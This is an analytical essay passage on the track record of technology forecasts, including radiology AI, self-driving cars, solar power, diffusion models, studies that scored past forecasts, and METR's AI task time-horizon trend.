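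In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he now expected a combination of AI and a radiologist to interpret most images, but he gave no date. By June 2026 he had moved back toward his original view. He said he had been "way early" and predicted, again without a date, that AI would eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted in a few tricky cases.

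Some software can read scans without a doctor. Since 2022 European rules have allowed a Lithuanian company, Oxipit, to sell ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays by itself when it classifies them as normal with high confidence. Danish researchers tested it on about 1,500 hospital X-rays, of which 429 were normal. It flagged 99% of the abnormal ones and could have cleared 120 of the normal ones without a radiologist. Those 120 were 8% of the total, so a radiologist would still have had to read the other 92%.

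American regulators have also allowed such products. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist. Its job is narrow enough to test thoroughly, and makers of radiology software could follow the same route. Most have chosen instead to sell software that assists radiologists, which needs much less evidence. So the law can't be the whole reason that no company sells a general automatic radiologist.

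Even the strongest claims from hospital managers cover a small part of radiologists' work. David Lubarsky, who heads a hospital network north of New York City, spoke on the same panel as Katz. He later said he had meant only low-risk patients with essentially negative scans, according to *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, a post by the radiology software company Rad AI. He said AI reads those scans correctly 99.97% of the time, as well as a radiologist. The percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly all such patients are healthy. If five in every 1,000 had cancer, a program that called every scan normal would be right 99.5% of the time.

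General-purpose AI models may change radiology faster than specialised products, because they can answer any question about an image instead of just one. In September 2025 researchers gave 50 difficult cases to radiologists, trainees and several leading models, in a test called Radiology's Last Exam. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45% and GPT-5, the best of the models, 30%. Two months later Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%, ahead of the trainees. Both models are now old, and the radiologists' lead has probably shrunk a lot. But a test of 50 hard cases doesn't show how often a model would miss something on an ordinary day or how well it would do on another hospital's scans. The FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI by September 2026, so hospitals can't yet buy one as a cleared product. However, Wu (2026) notes in *Training Radiologists in the Age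 of AI* that some tools can now draft preliminary interpretations.

If Hinton's forecast is judged on reading scans in general, the five-year version is at least five years late. The ten-year version has just missed its date, but under the 30% rule it has until late 2029, and at the present pace of AI it could well come true by then. It is therefore reasonable to defend that claim as only early.

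It does not justify the advice about training. A student who followed that advice in 2016 gave up a profession whose pay and vacancies rose for the next ten years. In Hinton's favour, that student might have practised until the 2050s, so a collapse of the profession in the 2030s would still have spoiled most of their career. But Hinton no longer forecasts a collapse. When the interviewer asked in June whether there would be fewer radiologists or more, he said, "I don't know for sure".

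## The six cases compared

The table below scores one well-known forecast from each case on the four questions of improvement, capability date, adoption date and form.

| Case | Forecast | Due | What happened | Questions failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Kurzweil, 1999: most text dictated, by software better than people | 2009 | Software matched transcribers in 2016; most people still type | Capability date, adoption date, form |
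| Self-driving cars | Brin, 2012: self-driving cars for everyone | 2017 | First public driverless service in 2020; still not for everyone | Capability date, adoption date, form |
| Virtual reality | Goldman Sachs, 2016: 125 million headsets shipped a year | 2025 | Fewer than 10 million | Adoption date, unless sales soar by late 2027 |
| Desktop video | Gilder, 1994: thousands of screenwriters able to make and distribute films | 2004 | 2007 | Form, in part |
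| Solar power | IEA, 2010: 180 GW of panels | 2024 | Early 2015 | Adoption date, since it came nine years early |
| Radiology | Hinton, 2016: software better than radiologists | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | As good on mammograms by 2023, but not on scans in general | Capability date (the ten-year version has until 2029 under the 30% rule), form |

The next table lists the trend in each case and what stood between it and wide use.

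| Case | Trend | Did it continue? | Threshold | Missing complement | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Fewer errors on recorded calls | Yes, after a slow patch in the 2000s | Easier than typing, corrections included | A private room, and a good way to edit by voice | Each user |
| Self-driving cars | Longer drives without help | Yes | As safe as a human driver, with nobody to step in | Vehicles, depots and remote staff in each city | State regulators |
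| Virtual reality | Sharper, cheaper headsets | Yes | Unknown | Software that owners return to | Each user |
| Desktop video | Cheaper cameras and editing | Yes | Broadcast quality on a home computer | Broadband, free hosting, search and payment | Cinemas and distributors |
| Solar power | Lower price per watt | Yes | Cheaper than other electricity | Power lines and storage | Governments and grid operators |
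| Radiology | Higher accuracy on single findings | Yes | As reliable as a doctor on any scan, in any hospital | Software that covers every finding and fits the hospital's systems | Regulators, insurers and hospitals |

### Causes that recur

All six technologies are much better or cheaper today than when the forecasts were made, so none of the forecasts failed on the first question. But solar power arrived nine years before the IEA's date, and most people still type today, 17 years after Kurzweil's date. Knowing that a technology will keep improving therefore doesn't help predict whether it will arrive early, late or never.

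In five of the six cases, people tracked one measure while adoption depended on something else. Transcription errors fell, for example, but writers still had to decide what to say. Cameras got cheaper, but filmmakers still had to pay actors. Only the solar chart tracked what buyers compared, the price of energy.

Forecasters also expected new technologies to replace what people already used, but they were mostly used alongside it. Speech recognition came to be used mainly on phones, homemade video became a new medium beside feature films, and radiologists use AI as one more tool. Self-driving cars arrived as taxis, though people had imagined family cars. Brooks writes that the meaning of "flying car" has also changed. In 2018 he used it for a vehicle that could both fly and drive on a road, but companies now use it for electric helicopters that have no wheels.

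Three of the technologies improved partly because others covered years of losses. German electricity customers paid for early solar panels, Google paid for YouTube's hosting, and Meta paid for headsets. The money helped improve all three, but it led to wide use only for solar and video. Subsidies also make an adoption trend fragile. Electric cars reached a record 10.5% of American car sales in the third quarter of 2025, as buyers hurried to claim an expiring subsidy, and Brooks notes that the share then fell.

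Other causes apply mainly to one case each. Developers of self-driving cars had to make failures hundreds of times rarer than any passenger could notice. The legal requirement for a professional's signature matters only in radiology. Virtual reality is the only case in which few people may want even a perfect product. Solar differs from the other five because its best-known forecaster was too cautious.

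### From launch to half the users

Several of these forecasters allowed no time between a product working and most people using it. Marketing researchers have had a way to estimate that time since 1969, when Frank Bass published a formula for the spread of new household goods.

Bass assumed that two things persuade people to adopt a product. One is the pull of the product itself, *p*, and the other is the pull of people who already use it, *q*. If F is the share of eventual users who have adopted so far, the chance that one of the others adopts in the next year is about *p* + *q*F. At launch nobody has the product, so only *p* counts. The share reached after *t* years is

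F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) e^(−(p+q)t))

Setting F to one half and solving for *t* gives the time to half of the eventual users:

t = ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q)

Across many products, mostly household durables, *p* averages about 0.03 and *q* about 0.38. With these averages, *q*/*p* is 12.7. Adding 2 gives 14.7, whose logarithm is 2.69, and dividing that by *p* + *q*, or 0.41, gives about 6.5 years. A product with a weaker pull takes longer.

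| *p* | *q* | Years to 10% of eventual users | Years to half | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.38 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 11.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 4.8 | 11.2 | 18.2 |

If Kurzweil's dictation software had arrived on time in 2009 and everybody had wanted it, the average figures would have put the halfway point around the end of 2015.

The larger problem is that F is a share of eventual users, and the forecaster has to supply the total. Early sales are a poor guide to it. If one product will eventually have 100 million users and a *p* of 0.01, and another will have a billion users and a *p* of 0.001, their early sales will be nearly the same when both have a *q* of 0.3.

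| Years after launch | Users of the first product (millions) | Users of the second product (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 11 | 12 |
| 10 | 41 | 60 |
| 15 | 77 | 231 |

After five years the two products' sales look almost the same, although one market is ten times the size of the other. Most real sales figures are too noisy to tell them apart even then.

VR headsets could be on either kind of path. With average values of *p* and *q*, first-time purchases peak after about six years, which would be 2022 counting from the Rift's release in 2016. Revenue at Meta's VR division peaked in 2021. A small, nearly full market would show this pattern, although the pandemic also lifted sales in 2020 and 2021.

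The videophone shows the risk of being too sure that demand is small. *Timing Technology* argues that early videophones failed because they weren't good enough. Critics used to blame a lack of demand, asking who would want to put on makeup before answering a call, but people made video calls once phones made them easy.

Bass's formula also assumes that anyone who wants the product can get it. That is roughly true of headsets and dictation apps, but not of robotaxis, which most cities still don't have.

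### Forty-five years, on average

The time from invention to use is much longer when whole countries adopt a technology. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Few countries recorded the year in which they first used steamships or electricity in earnest, so Comin and Hobijn (2008) inferred it from how use later grew. Use of a new technology climbs steeply at first and then flattens. If one country's curve is still steep when another's has flattened, the first country probably started later, even if it now uses more of the technology. This method dates the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so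 the lag was 25 years for the United States and 113 for Japan.

The method often fails. Comin and Hobijn could use only 836 of their 1,278 estimates, and many of the rest implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention. The usable estimates also vary widely. In the working paper, which has a slightly higher average of 47 years, the median is 35 and the standard deviation is 39. A forecaster who applied the average to a particular technology would often be wrong by decades.

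Adoption lags have shortened by about 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented, and this rate was nearly the same before and after 1950. Railways and steamships took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years.

The lag can't keep falling by 4.3 years per decade. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies and put the average lag for personal computers, which they date from 1973, at 14 years. At that pace, the lag would reach zero for anything invented after about 2006. They instead fitted a decline of about 1.1% for each later year of invention, which halves the lag about every 62 years and never brings it to zero.

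Some of the recent shortening comes from the choice of starting point. Fink and colleagues date solar power from the silicon cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, which gives an average lag of 56 years. They date 4G mobile networks from the first commercial service, in Norway in 2009, and get a lag of two years. If they had dated solar power from 2000, when Germany began its guaranteed prices, the lag would be about ten years. Their data also end in 2023, so 4G could not have shown a lag of more than 14 years. But these choices can't account for the shortening among older technologies, which mostly happened before mobile phones existed.

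The lag ends when a country starts to use a technology, and most of its people may not adopt it until decades later. The data also includes only technologies that spread widely, so forecasters can't use it to estimate how many inventions fail.

### Why factories waited for the motor

Electric motors in American factories are the best-studied example of what happens during such a lag. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power, according to a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David, quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023). *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that the share was just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

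In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. Later many gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then remove the shafts, put up lighter, single-story buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and change one department without stopping the whole factory.

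Factory owners had sensible reasons to wait. David blamed much of the delay on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". The new layouts also needed architects and engineers who had worked out the details in many kinds of factory. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, once regional utilities had largely escaped regulation by individual towns. In the 1920s the economy favoured investment in new plants, and the end of mass immigration had made labour much more expensive.

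The gains came late but quickly. For about three decades, manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used had grown by less than 1% a year. From 1919 to 1929, it grew by more than 5% a year. David and Wright found that this growth was faster in 13 of the 14 main industry groups than in the decade before.

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, found that electricity saved factories energy, but that the extra output from the same labour and capital mattered more. This larger benefit depended on when owners rebuilt their factories. A forecaster in 1890 would probably have compared the costs of steam and electric power, which would have been the wrong measure for predicting adoption.

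Radiology most resembles the factories. Hospitals have mostly added AI programs to their existing routines, as factory owners once attached motors to their old shafts. Solar power resembles the factories least, because power companies had little to reorganise.

### Brooks's time scales

Brooks (2026) argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people make bad forecasts by jumping between processes that run at different speeds. A research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Hype can build within months. A well-engineered software product typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass use, and a hardware product takes longer. Reshaping an economy takes more than 50 years of large-scale use.

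After the laboratory stage, a technology often improves quickly, with a major refinement of the same idea every six months or so. It gets most of its attention during this period, and a forecaster who assumes that deployment will move at the same speed will predict it decades too early.

Brooks's main hardware example is the self-driving car. In 1987 he saw a talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public 33 years later. His software example is Linux, an operating system that began in 1991 and that Microsoft adopted in 2012. Microsoft's decision is an odd way to date Linux's adoption, but Android phones, which run on Linux, had overtaken all other smartphones by about then, so 20 years seems a fair estimate.

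Brooks's time scales are too long for some of the other cases. Professional film and television editors moved to computers in about a decade. Touchscreens replaced physical keys on most new smartphones within five years. Productivity in American factories began to surge less than 40 years after the first power stations opened. Brooks picked his own examples, so they are better evidence that long delays are common than that short ones are rare.

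A commenter asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, so that what once took 50 years might now take ten. Brooks replied that this was the mistake of thinking that this time is different. But Comin and Hobijn found that lags had been shortening for two centuries, so one can expect a shorter lag without believing that the present is special. Their lag ends when a country starts using a technology, however, so their finding is only weak evidence that companies now reorganise any faster than factory owners did.

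### When a trend gave a usable date

The cases suggest four conditions under which a forecaster can turn a trend into a date:

1. The chart measures the thing on which buyers or users decide.
2. Somebody can state the threshold as a number before the technology reaches it.
3. Buyers already do the job, and can switch without waiting for a complement or changing how they work.
4. Nobody else has to give permission or money.

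Only the first two are needed to predict when a technology will reach a given capability. The forecast that fitted them best was the IBM researchers' 2015 prediction about recorded phone calls, which came true years early.

**Solar power** meets the first two conditions better than any other case that involves buyers. The price trend predicted when panels would become cheap, though with a wide margin of error. But solar fits the fourth condition badly, because it needed subsidies in its early years. The IEA could see the price trend but didn't use it, and its forecast was off by nine years.

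**Speech recognition** met the third condition for doctors and lawyers, who were used to dictating and adopted it early. Office workers would have had to learn to compose aloud. Touchscreen phones also required users to learn a new way to type, which should have slowed adoption, but people switched within the five years Gates forecast in 2008. They replaced their phones often, and a large screen was useful for much more than typing. The third condition is therefore too strict when a new product offers enough to make up for the learning it requires.

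**Self-driving cars** have a clear threshold in the human crash rate, but for years developers had driven too few miles to measure their own crash rates. Waymo has now driven enough, but its injury rate has not fallen steadily, so there is still no smooth trend to extrapolate. Waymo's growth depends on how many cars it can put on the road and on what each state allows.

**Virtual reality** meets the fourth condition almost perfectly. Goldman Sachs's forecast was still far too high, because nobody knew how good the technology had to get before people would adopt it, or whether enough people were waiting for it to get that good.

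**Desktop video** met all four conditions for professional editors, who switched quickly. Gilder's forecast about screenwriters did not meet the third condition, because all the complements were missing in 1994. The forecast still falls just within the 30% margin because YouTube happened to supply the last complement in time.

**Radiology** meets the first two conditions in narrow tasks such as reading mammograms. But no single score measures the rest of a radiologist's job, and adoption also depends on the law and insurers.

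These conditions deserve little confidence because they come from the same six cases they are supposed to explain. Four yes-or-no conditions allow 16 combinations, and six cases can cover at most six of them. The scores also depend on which forecast represents each case. Replacing Kurzweil's forecast with Gates's 2004 prediction of "speech in every device" would change speech recognition from a failure to a success.

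The selection is also biased towards famous disappointments, and even a random sample of six would be far too small to estimate the success rate. So far only Gilder's date has fallen inside the 30% margin. With one success in six, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from under 1% to 64%. If Hinton's ten-year forecast comes true by 2029, the interval becomes 4% to 78%.

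## Studies that scored hundreds of forecasts

Researchers have scored much larger samples of forecasts since the 1970s. The success rate ranged from about 10% in one sample to nearly 90% in another, largely because the researchers defined success very differently.

### Fewer than half came true

Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Technical experts did hardly better than anyone else, and expertise in the particular field made no difference. People who expected things to stay the same did about as well as people who expected change. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which fits most of the six cases.

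In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright asked eight technologists and futurists to grade the forecasts, and reported the results in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes their five-point scale: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for "not yet", 4 for wrong, and 5 for "What were they thinking?" A forecast passed if its average grade was 2 or lower.

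About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. About 80% of those in computing and communication did, but in each of the other eight fields, half or fewer passed. The judges gave some of their best grades to cheap worldwide communication and "pervasive business use of computers", and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) quotes Albright's explanation that "sustained trends of increasing capabilities and declining costs" in computing were already apparent in 1967. Schnaars made the same exception for computers in 1989. This is good evidence that a steady trend helps forecasters, although a forecast of "pervasive" use at some point in the next 33 years is imprecise.

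Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their main list. They put another 25 innovations on a "less likely" list, with odds of up to five to one in favour, so Muehlhauser infers that they thought each item on the main list was more than 83% likely. Someone who bet on all 100 items on the main list, risking $5 to win $1 each time, would have won $45 and lost $275.

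### Trends against expert opinion

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of a forecast and found that only two affected accuracy. Quantitative forecasts did better than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. Under the 30% rule, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, according to Kott and Perconti. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and that quantitative methods work best for predicting when.

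Mullins, who also worked on that study, then applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more. The 2018 sample came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Mullins sorted the forecasts by method, and the table omits two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts analysed | Event happened within the 30% margin | Event had happened at all |
|---|---|---|---|
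| Extending a measured trend | 78 | 49% | 67% |
| Describing a trend without numbers | 36 | 42% | 69% |
| Computer or economic models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 31% | 50% |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between measured trends and expert opinion, but it could explain the gap between trends and models. In the last column, experts did worst even at predicting whether the event would happen, which goes against the earlier finding about them.

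Mullins estimated how often a random guess would pass, assuming that the guesser picks a year between 1 and 36 years ahead and the event happens at a random time in the next 59 years. The 30% margin is about 11 years wide on average, so roughly a fifth of guesses succeed (Mullins's exact figure is 21%). Expert opinion succeeded only 17% of the time, although the study concludes that every method beats guessing. The statistical test could show only that a method was worse than guessing, and 58 forecasts were too few to show that for experts. The comparison is a little unfair to experts because the guesser's events always happen.

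These results suggest that extrapolating a trend can work better than asking an expert. For solar power, the price trend did better than the IEA. But Mullins's evidence that trends beat experts on technology rests heavily on one NASA document that did well and one RAND report that did poorly. Sixty of the 61 expert forecasts that Mullins could check came from the RAND report, published in 1964. Of the 80 forecasts from measured trends, half came from a United Nations study of urban and rural population, which changes slowly. Another 28 came from NASA's *Outlook for Space*, and 68% of those succeeded.

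Mullins also found that longer-range forecasts were no less accurate. The success rate was about a third at 10 years, at 11–20 years and beyond 20 years, whereas Fye and colleagues found a steep fall after ten. The two studies drew on different documents, and Open Philanthropy chose Mullins's documents partly for their analytical rigour, which may have helped the long-range forecasts. Nobody has settled which result is more typical.

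The trend forecasts in these studies also predict only the future value of a measurement, not what people will give up because of it. Wise's results suggest that what people will give up is harder to predict.

### Early as often as late

In both studies, events came early about as often as late, whereas solar power was the only one of the six cases to come well ahead of its forecast. Forecasts based on measured trends that came true did so seven months late on average, and the typical miss in either direction was a little over five years. The events that experts forecast came about six years early on average, so the experts were too cautious about the things that did happen.

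Timing errors can be measured only for events that happen, though. Of the 423 forecasts that Mullins analysed, 236 had come true by the time of scoring and 187 had not. The analysis also left out 12 forecasts whose events came more than 23 years late. Some of the 187 could never come true late, such as a forecast of economic growth that the economy missed. But if half of the 187 count as late events, and the 236 split evenly between early and late, about 64% of the events are late.

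Long-range forecasters were too optimistic about how many of their predictions would come true, and most of the famous disappointments are predictions that never did. For the predictions that did come true, the forecast dates do not seem to have been too early on average.

Mullins's team found 761 forecasts clear enough to assess, but had enough time and good enough records to check the outcomes of only 435 (57%). Of those, 152 (35%) succeeded. The rate would be 20% if all the unchecked forecasts had failed and 63% if all had succeeded. The true rate is probably nearer 35% than either extreme, but the unchecked forecasts are unlikely to be a random selection, since people usually keep better records of technologies that were built than of those that weren't.

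### Ready, on sale or common

Anyone who writes a scoring rule has to decide whether a forecast comes true when the technology exists or only when it is common, the two readings in Mullins's flying-car example.

Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts in or before 2018, from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". A forecast was entirely true if somebody, anywhere in the world, had tested a complete system, offered it for sale or begun to use it, even as an experiment. Kott and Perconti chose this rule because armies often don't buy a new weapon until they need it, so adoption is a poor measure of technical progress.

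The average grade was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication and computing averaged 0.87, and forecasts about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright's and Fye's studies also found that people forecast computing better than most other things.

The rule is reasonable for planning research but very lenient for judging adoption. All six technologies in the cases would pass it today, including virtual reality. The score also depends on how much partial credit a forecast gets. By the same grades, 73% of the forecasts were more than half right, and 81% were at least half right. The pass rate was 89% if a forecast needed only to point to a promising area of research.

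Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, used a much stricter test. The editors of MIT's *Technology Review* named ten emerging technologies in each of 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005, and said they would soon have "a profound impact on the economy". Funk looked up their sales, mostly for 2015. Only four of the 40 had passed $10 billion a year: data mining, power grid control, biometrics and distributed storage. Fourteen had sales below $100 million, and seven were too vague to have a measurable market.

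Funk also counted the technologies the magazine had missed, which few other researchers have tried. Eight of these had passed $10 billion in sales by 2015, including smartphones at $400 billion and cloud computing at $175 billion. The count is useful because a forecaster can score well by predicting only safe things and missing everything important. But Funk picked the eight after they had succeeded, and 2015 was early to judge some of the magazine's choices. Natural language processing, which it chose in 2001, had sales of $1–5 billion in 2015 and is now the basis of chatbots.

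Funk blames the magazine's reliance on university researchers, whose suggestions sounded more like academic fields ("glycomics", "metabolomics") than products. The technologies that grew large mostly became affordable because chips, memory and internet connections kept improving. Funk therefore recommends following rapidly improving components and asking what products they will make possible. Examples in 2017 included ride sharing, drones, driverless vehicles, and virtual and augmented reality. Driverless taxis have arrived, while headsets still have a small market, so the method finds good candidates but doesn't show which ones people will want.

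*Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations* (Shekelle and Goldman, 2018) used one of the more lenient standards to score an expert panel's 2001 forecasts about Alzheimer's disease and heart disease. New experts judged 15 of the 17 forecasts close to correct or "directionally correct", and identified three breakthroughs that the panel had not predicted. Anyone who expects progress will get the direction right most of the time, so counting directionally correct forecasts as successes mostly rewards the assumption that technology improves.

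| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled or on the way | Under half |
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 | Average grade of "good" or better by 2000 | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, on technology | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, on many subjects | Within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
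| Kott and Perconti | 81, on military technology | Ready anywhere in the world | Average grade 0.76 |
| Funk | 40 "breakthroughs" | Sales above $10 billion | 10% |
| Shekelle and Goldman | 17, on medicine | Right or roughly right direction | 88% |

Few studies have scored forecasts of adoption dates on this scale. Kott and Perconti describe one by the TechCast project, which forecasts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. The project reported average errors of +3/−1 years on ten-year forecasts. That would be an excellent record, but the project scored its own forecasts and seems to have relied on expert opinion to judge whether a technology had reached 30%.

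### Kurzweil's 86% and 7%

Scorers have disagreed widely about Ray Kurzweil's forecasts. The 86% comes from 147 predictions, of which 115 counted as correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. Without those 12, the score is 78%. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, repeated the 86% in an article that linked to Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Dan Luu, a software engineer, graded that list and found four of 59 correct, or 7%.

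The two scores partly cover different predictions. Kurzweil's 86% was for predictions about 2009, made about ten years ahead. More than half of the Wikipedia list is about 2019, and those predictions did worse. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who organised volunteers to grade the 2009 and 2019 predictions, found a similar pattern. Karnofsky reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that for 2009, the volunteers gave about as many "true" and "weakly true" grades as "false" and "weakly false" ones. For 2019, 52% of the grades were plain "false", and "false" and "weakly false" grades together outnumbered "true" and "weakly true" ones by almost three to one.

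The wording of a prediction affects its score as much as the date does. Kurzweil predicted that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use by 2019. Neural networks were widely used by then, but genetic algorithms, which solve problems by imitating evolution, were not. Luu marked the prediction wrong because it joined the two with "and", although neural networks were one of the most important developments of the decade. If a forecaster is right about each of two independent things 60% of the time, a scorer who requires both to be right passes 36% of the pairs, while a scorer who gives half marks for each awards 60%.

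The share of "true" predictions for 2019 depends on how the volunteers' grades are combined. If all the grades are pooled, 12% are "true". Luu objected that volunteers had chosen which predictions to skip, so pooling gave some predictions more weight than others. Averaging the grades for each prediction first leaves only 3 of 105 (3%) "true". But averaging pulls scores towards the middle, so it also cuts the share of "false" predictions from 52% to 30%. The 3% therefore understates Kurzweil's accuracy, and the 86% overstates it.

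Luu and the volunteers agree that the predictions for 2019 went badly. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much credit to give predictions that were late or half right. The strict scores are more useful to anyone who needs to know when a technology will be adopted.

### Who forecast well

Luu also graded other well-known futurists, and none did well. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, and Patrick Dixon, who writes for business readers, scored 10%. To find out what works, Luu also looked at people remembered for being right. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions from 2004 right. Memos that Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives wrote in the 1990s were too vague about dates to score but very accurate about the internet.

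According to Luu, good forecasters know their subject in detail and study their own mistakes, while poor ones apply one big idea to everything, most often exponential growth. Dixon saw correctly that phone lines were getting cheaper, and concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. But people didn't need the extra lines, especially once they had mobile phones.

This is plausible, but Wise found that expertise in a field made no difference. Wise compared experts and non-experts across a whole sample, whereas Luu acknowledges choosing the good forecasters after knowing they had been right. Gates knew a great deal about speech recognition, but most of his dates for it were wrong. Detailed knowledge may help people predict what is coming without helping them much with the year.

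Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid choosing forecasters because they had been right. He asked the firm Arb Research to score the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because they were famous for their stories rather than their accuracy. The firm searched 475 files, about a third of their non-fiction, and left out their fiction. The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead.

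| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out the ambiguous | Right, counting the ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and read books. He wrongly predicted that television would appear in transparent cubes by then. Arb Research also rated how surprising each prediction was at the time. Of the predictions rated hardest, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Heinlein got 1 of 17.

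Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, reported for the firm that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky went a little further, calling the overall record "fine". He was arguing that people should take long-range forecasts about AI seriously, because researchers who spend thousands of hours on a question should do better than novelists guessing casually. Luu replied that Karnofsky had left out near misses, which should count as misses, and that some of the "right" predictions were hardly predictions, such as a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sport.

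Luu's objections are both fair, but the first makes little difference, because counting every near miss as wrong lowers the scores by only 4 to 9 percentage points. The second is more serious, because the scores depend on what a scorer accepts as a prediction. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and grade the predictions in one Asimov article, using much the same rules as Arb Research. The model and Arb's human graders found 10 predictions in common and gave 7 of them the same grade.

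The bigger limitation is that most of the three writers' predictions had no date, so Arb Research usually assigned them the same author's average forecast horizon. Its scores are therefore some evidence that thoughtful people can foresee developments decades ahead, but almost none that they can predict when those developments will happen.

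## Forecasts about generative AI

People who forecast generative AI usually give dates, unlike the three science fiction writers. Many extend a measured trend, the method that scored best in Mullins's sample. OpenAI's ChatGPT brought generative AI to the public only in November 2022, so the forecasts whose dates have passed looked at most a few years ahead.

### The length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known capability trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

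METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks whose results a computer can check, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that links the model's chance of success, P, to the human time, *t*. One way to write such a curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

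Here *h* is the time horizon, and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, P is one half.

According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time was about a quarter of its 50% horizon, which corresponds to a *β* of 1. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would then succeed 80% of the time on ten-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR does not measure the 99% level, so the 24-minute figure is an extrapolation.

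The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AI is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. The professionals start without background knowledge of the project, like a new employee, so somebody who knew it might need much less time.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
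| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | By September 2026 | About a work week |

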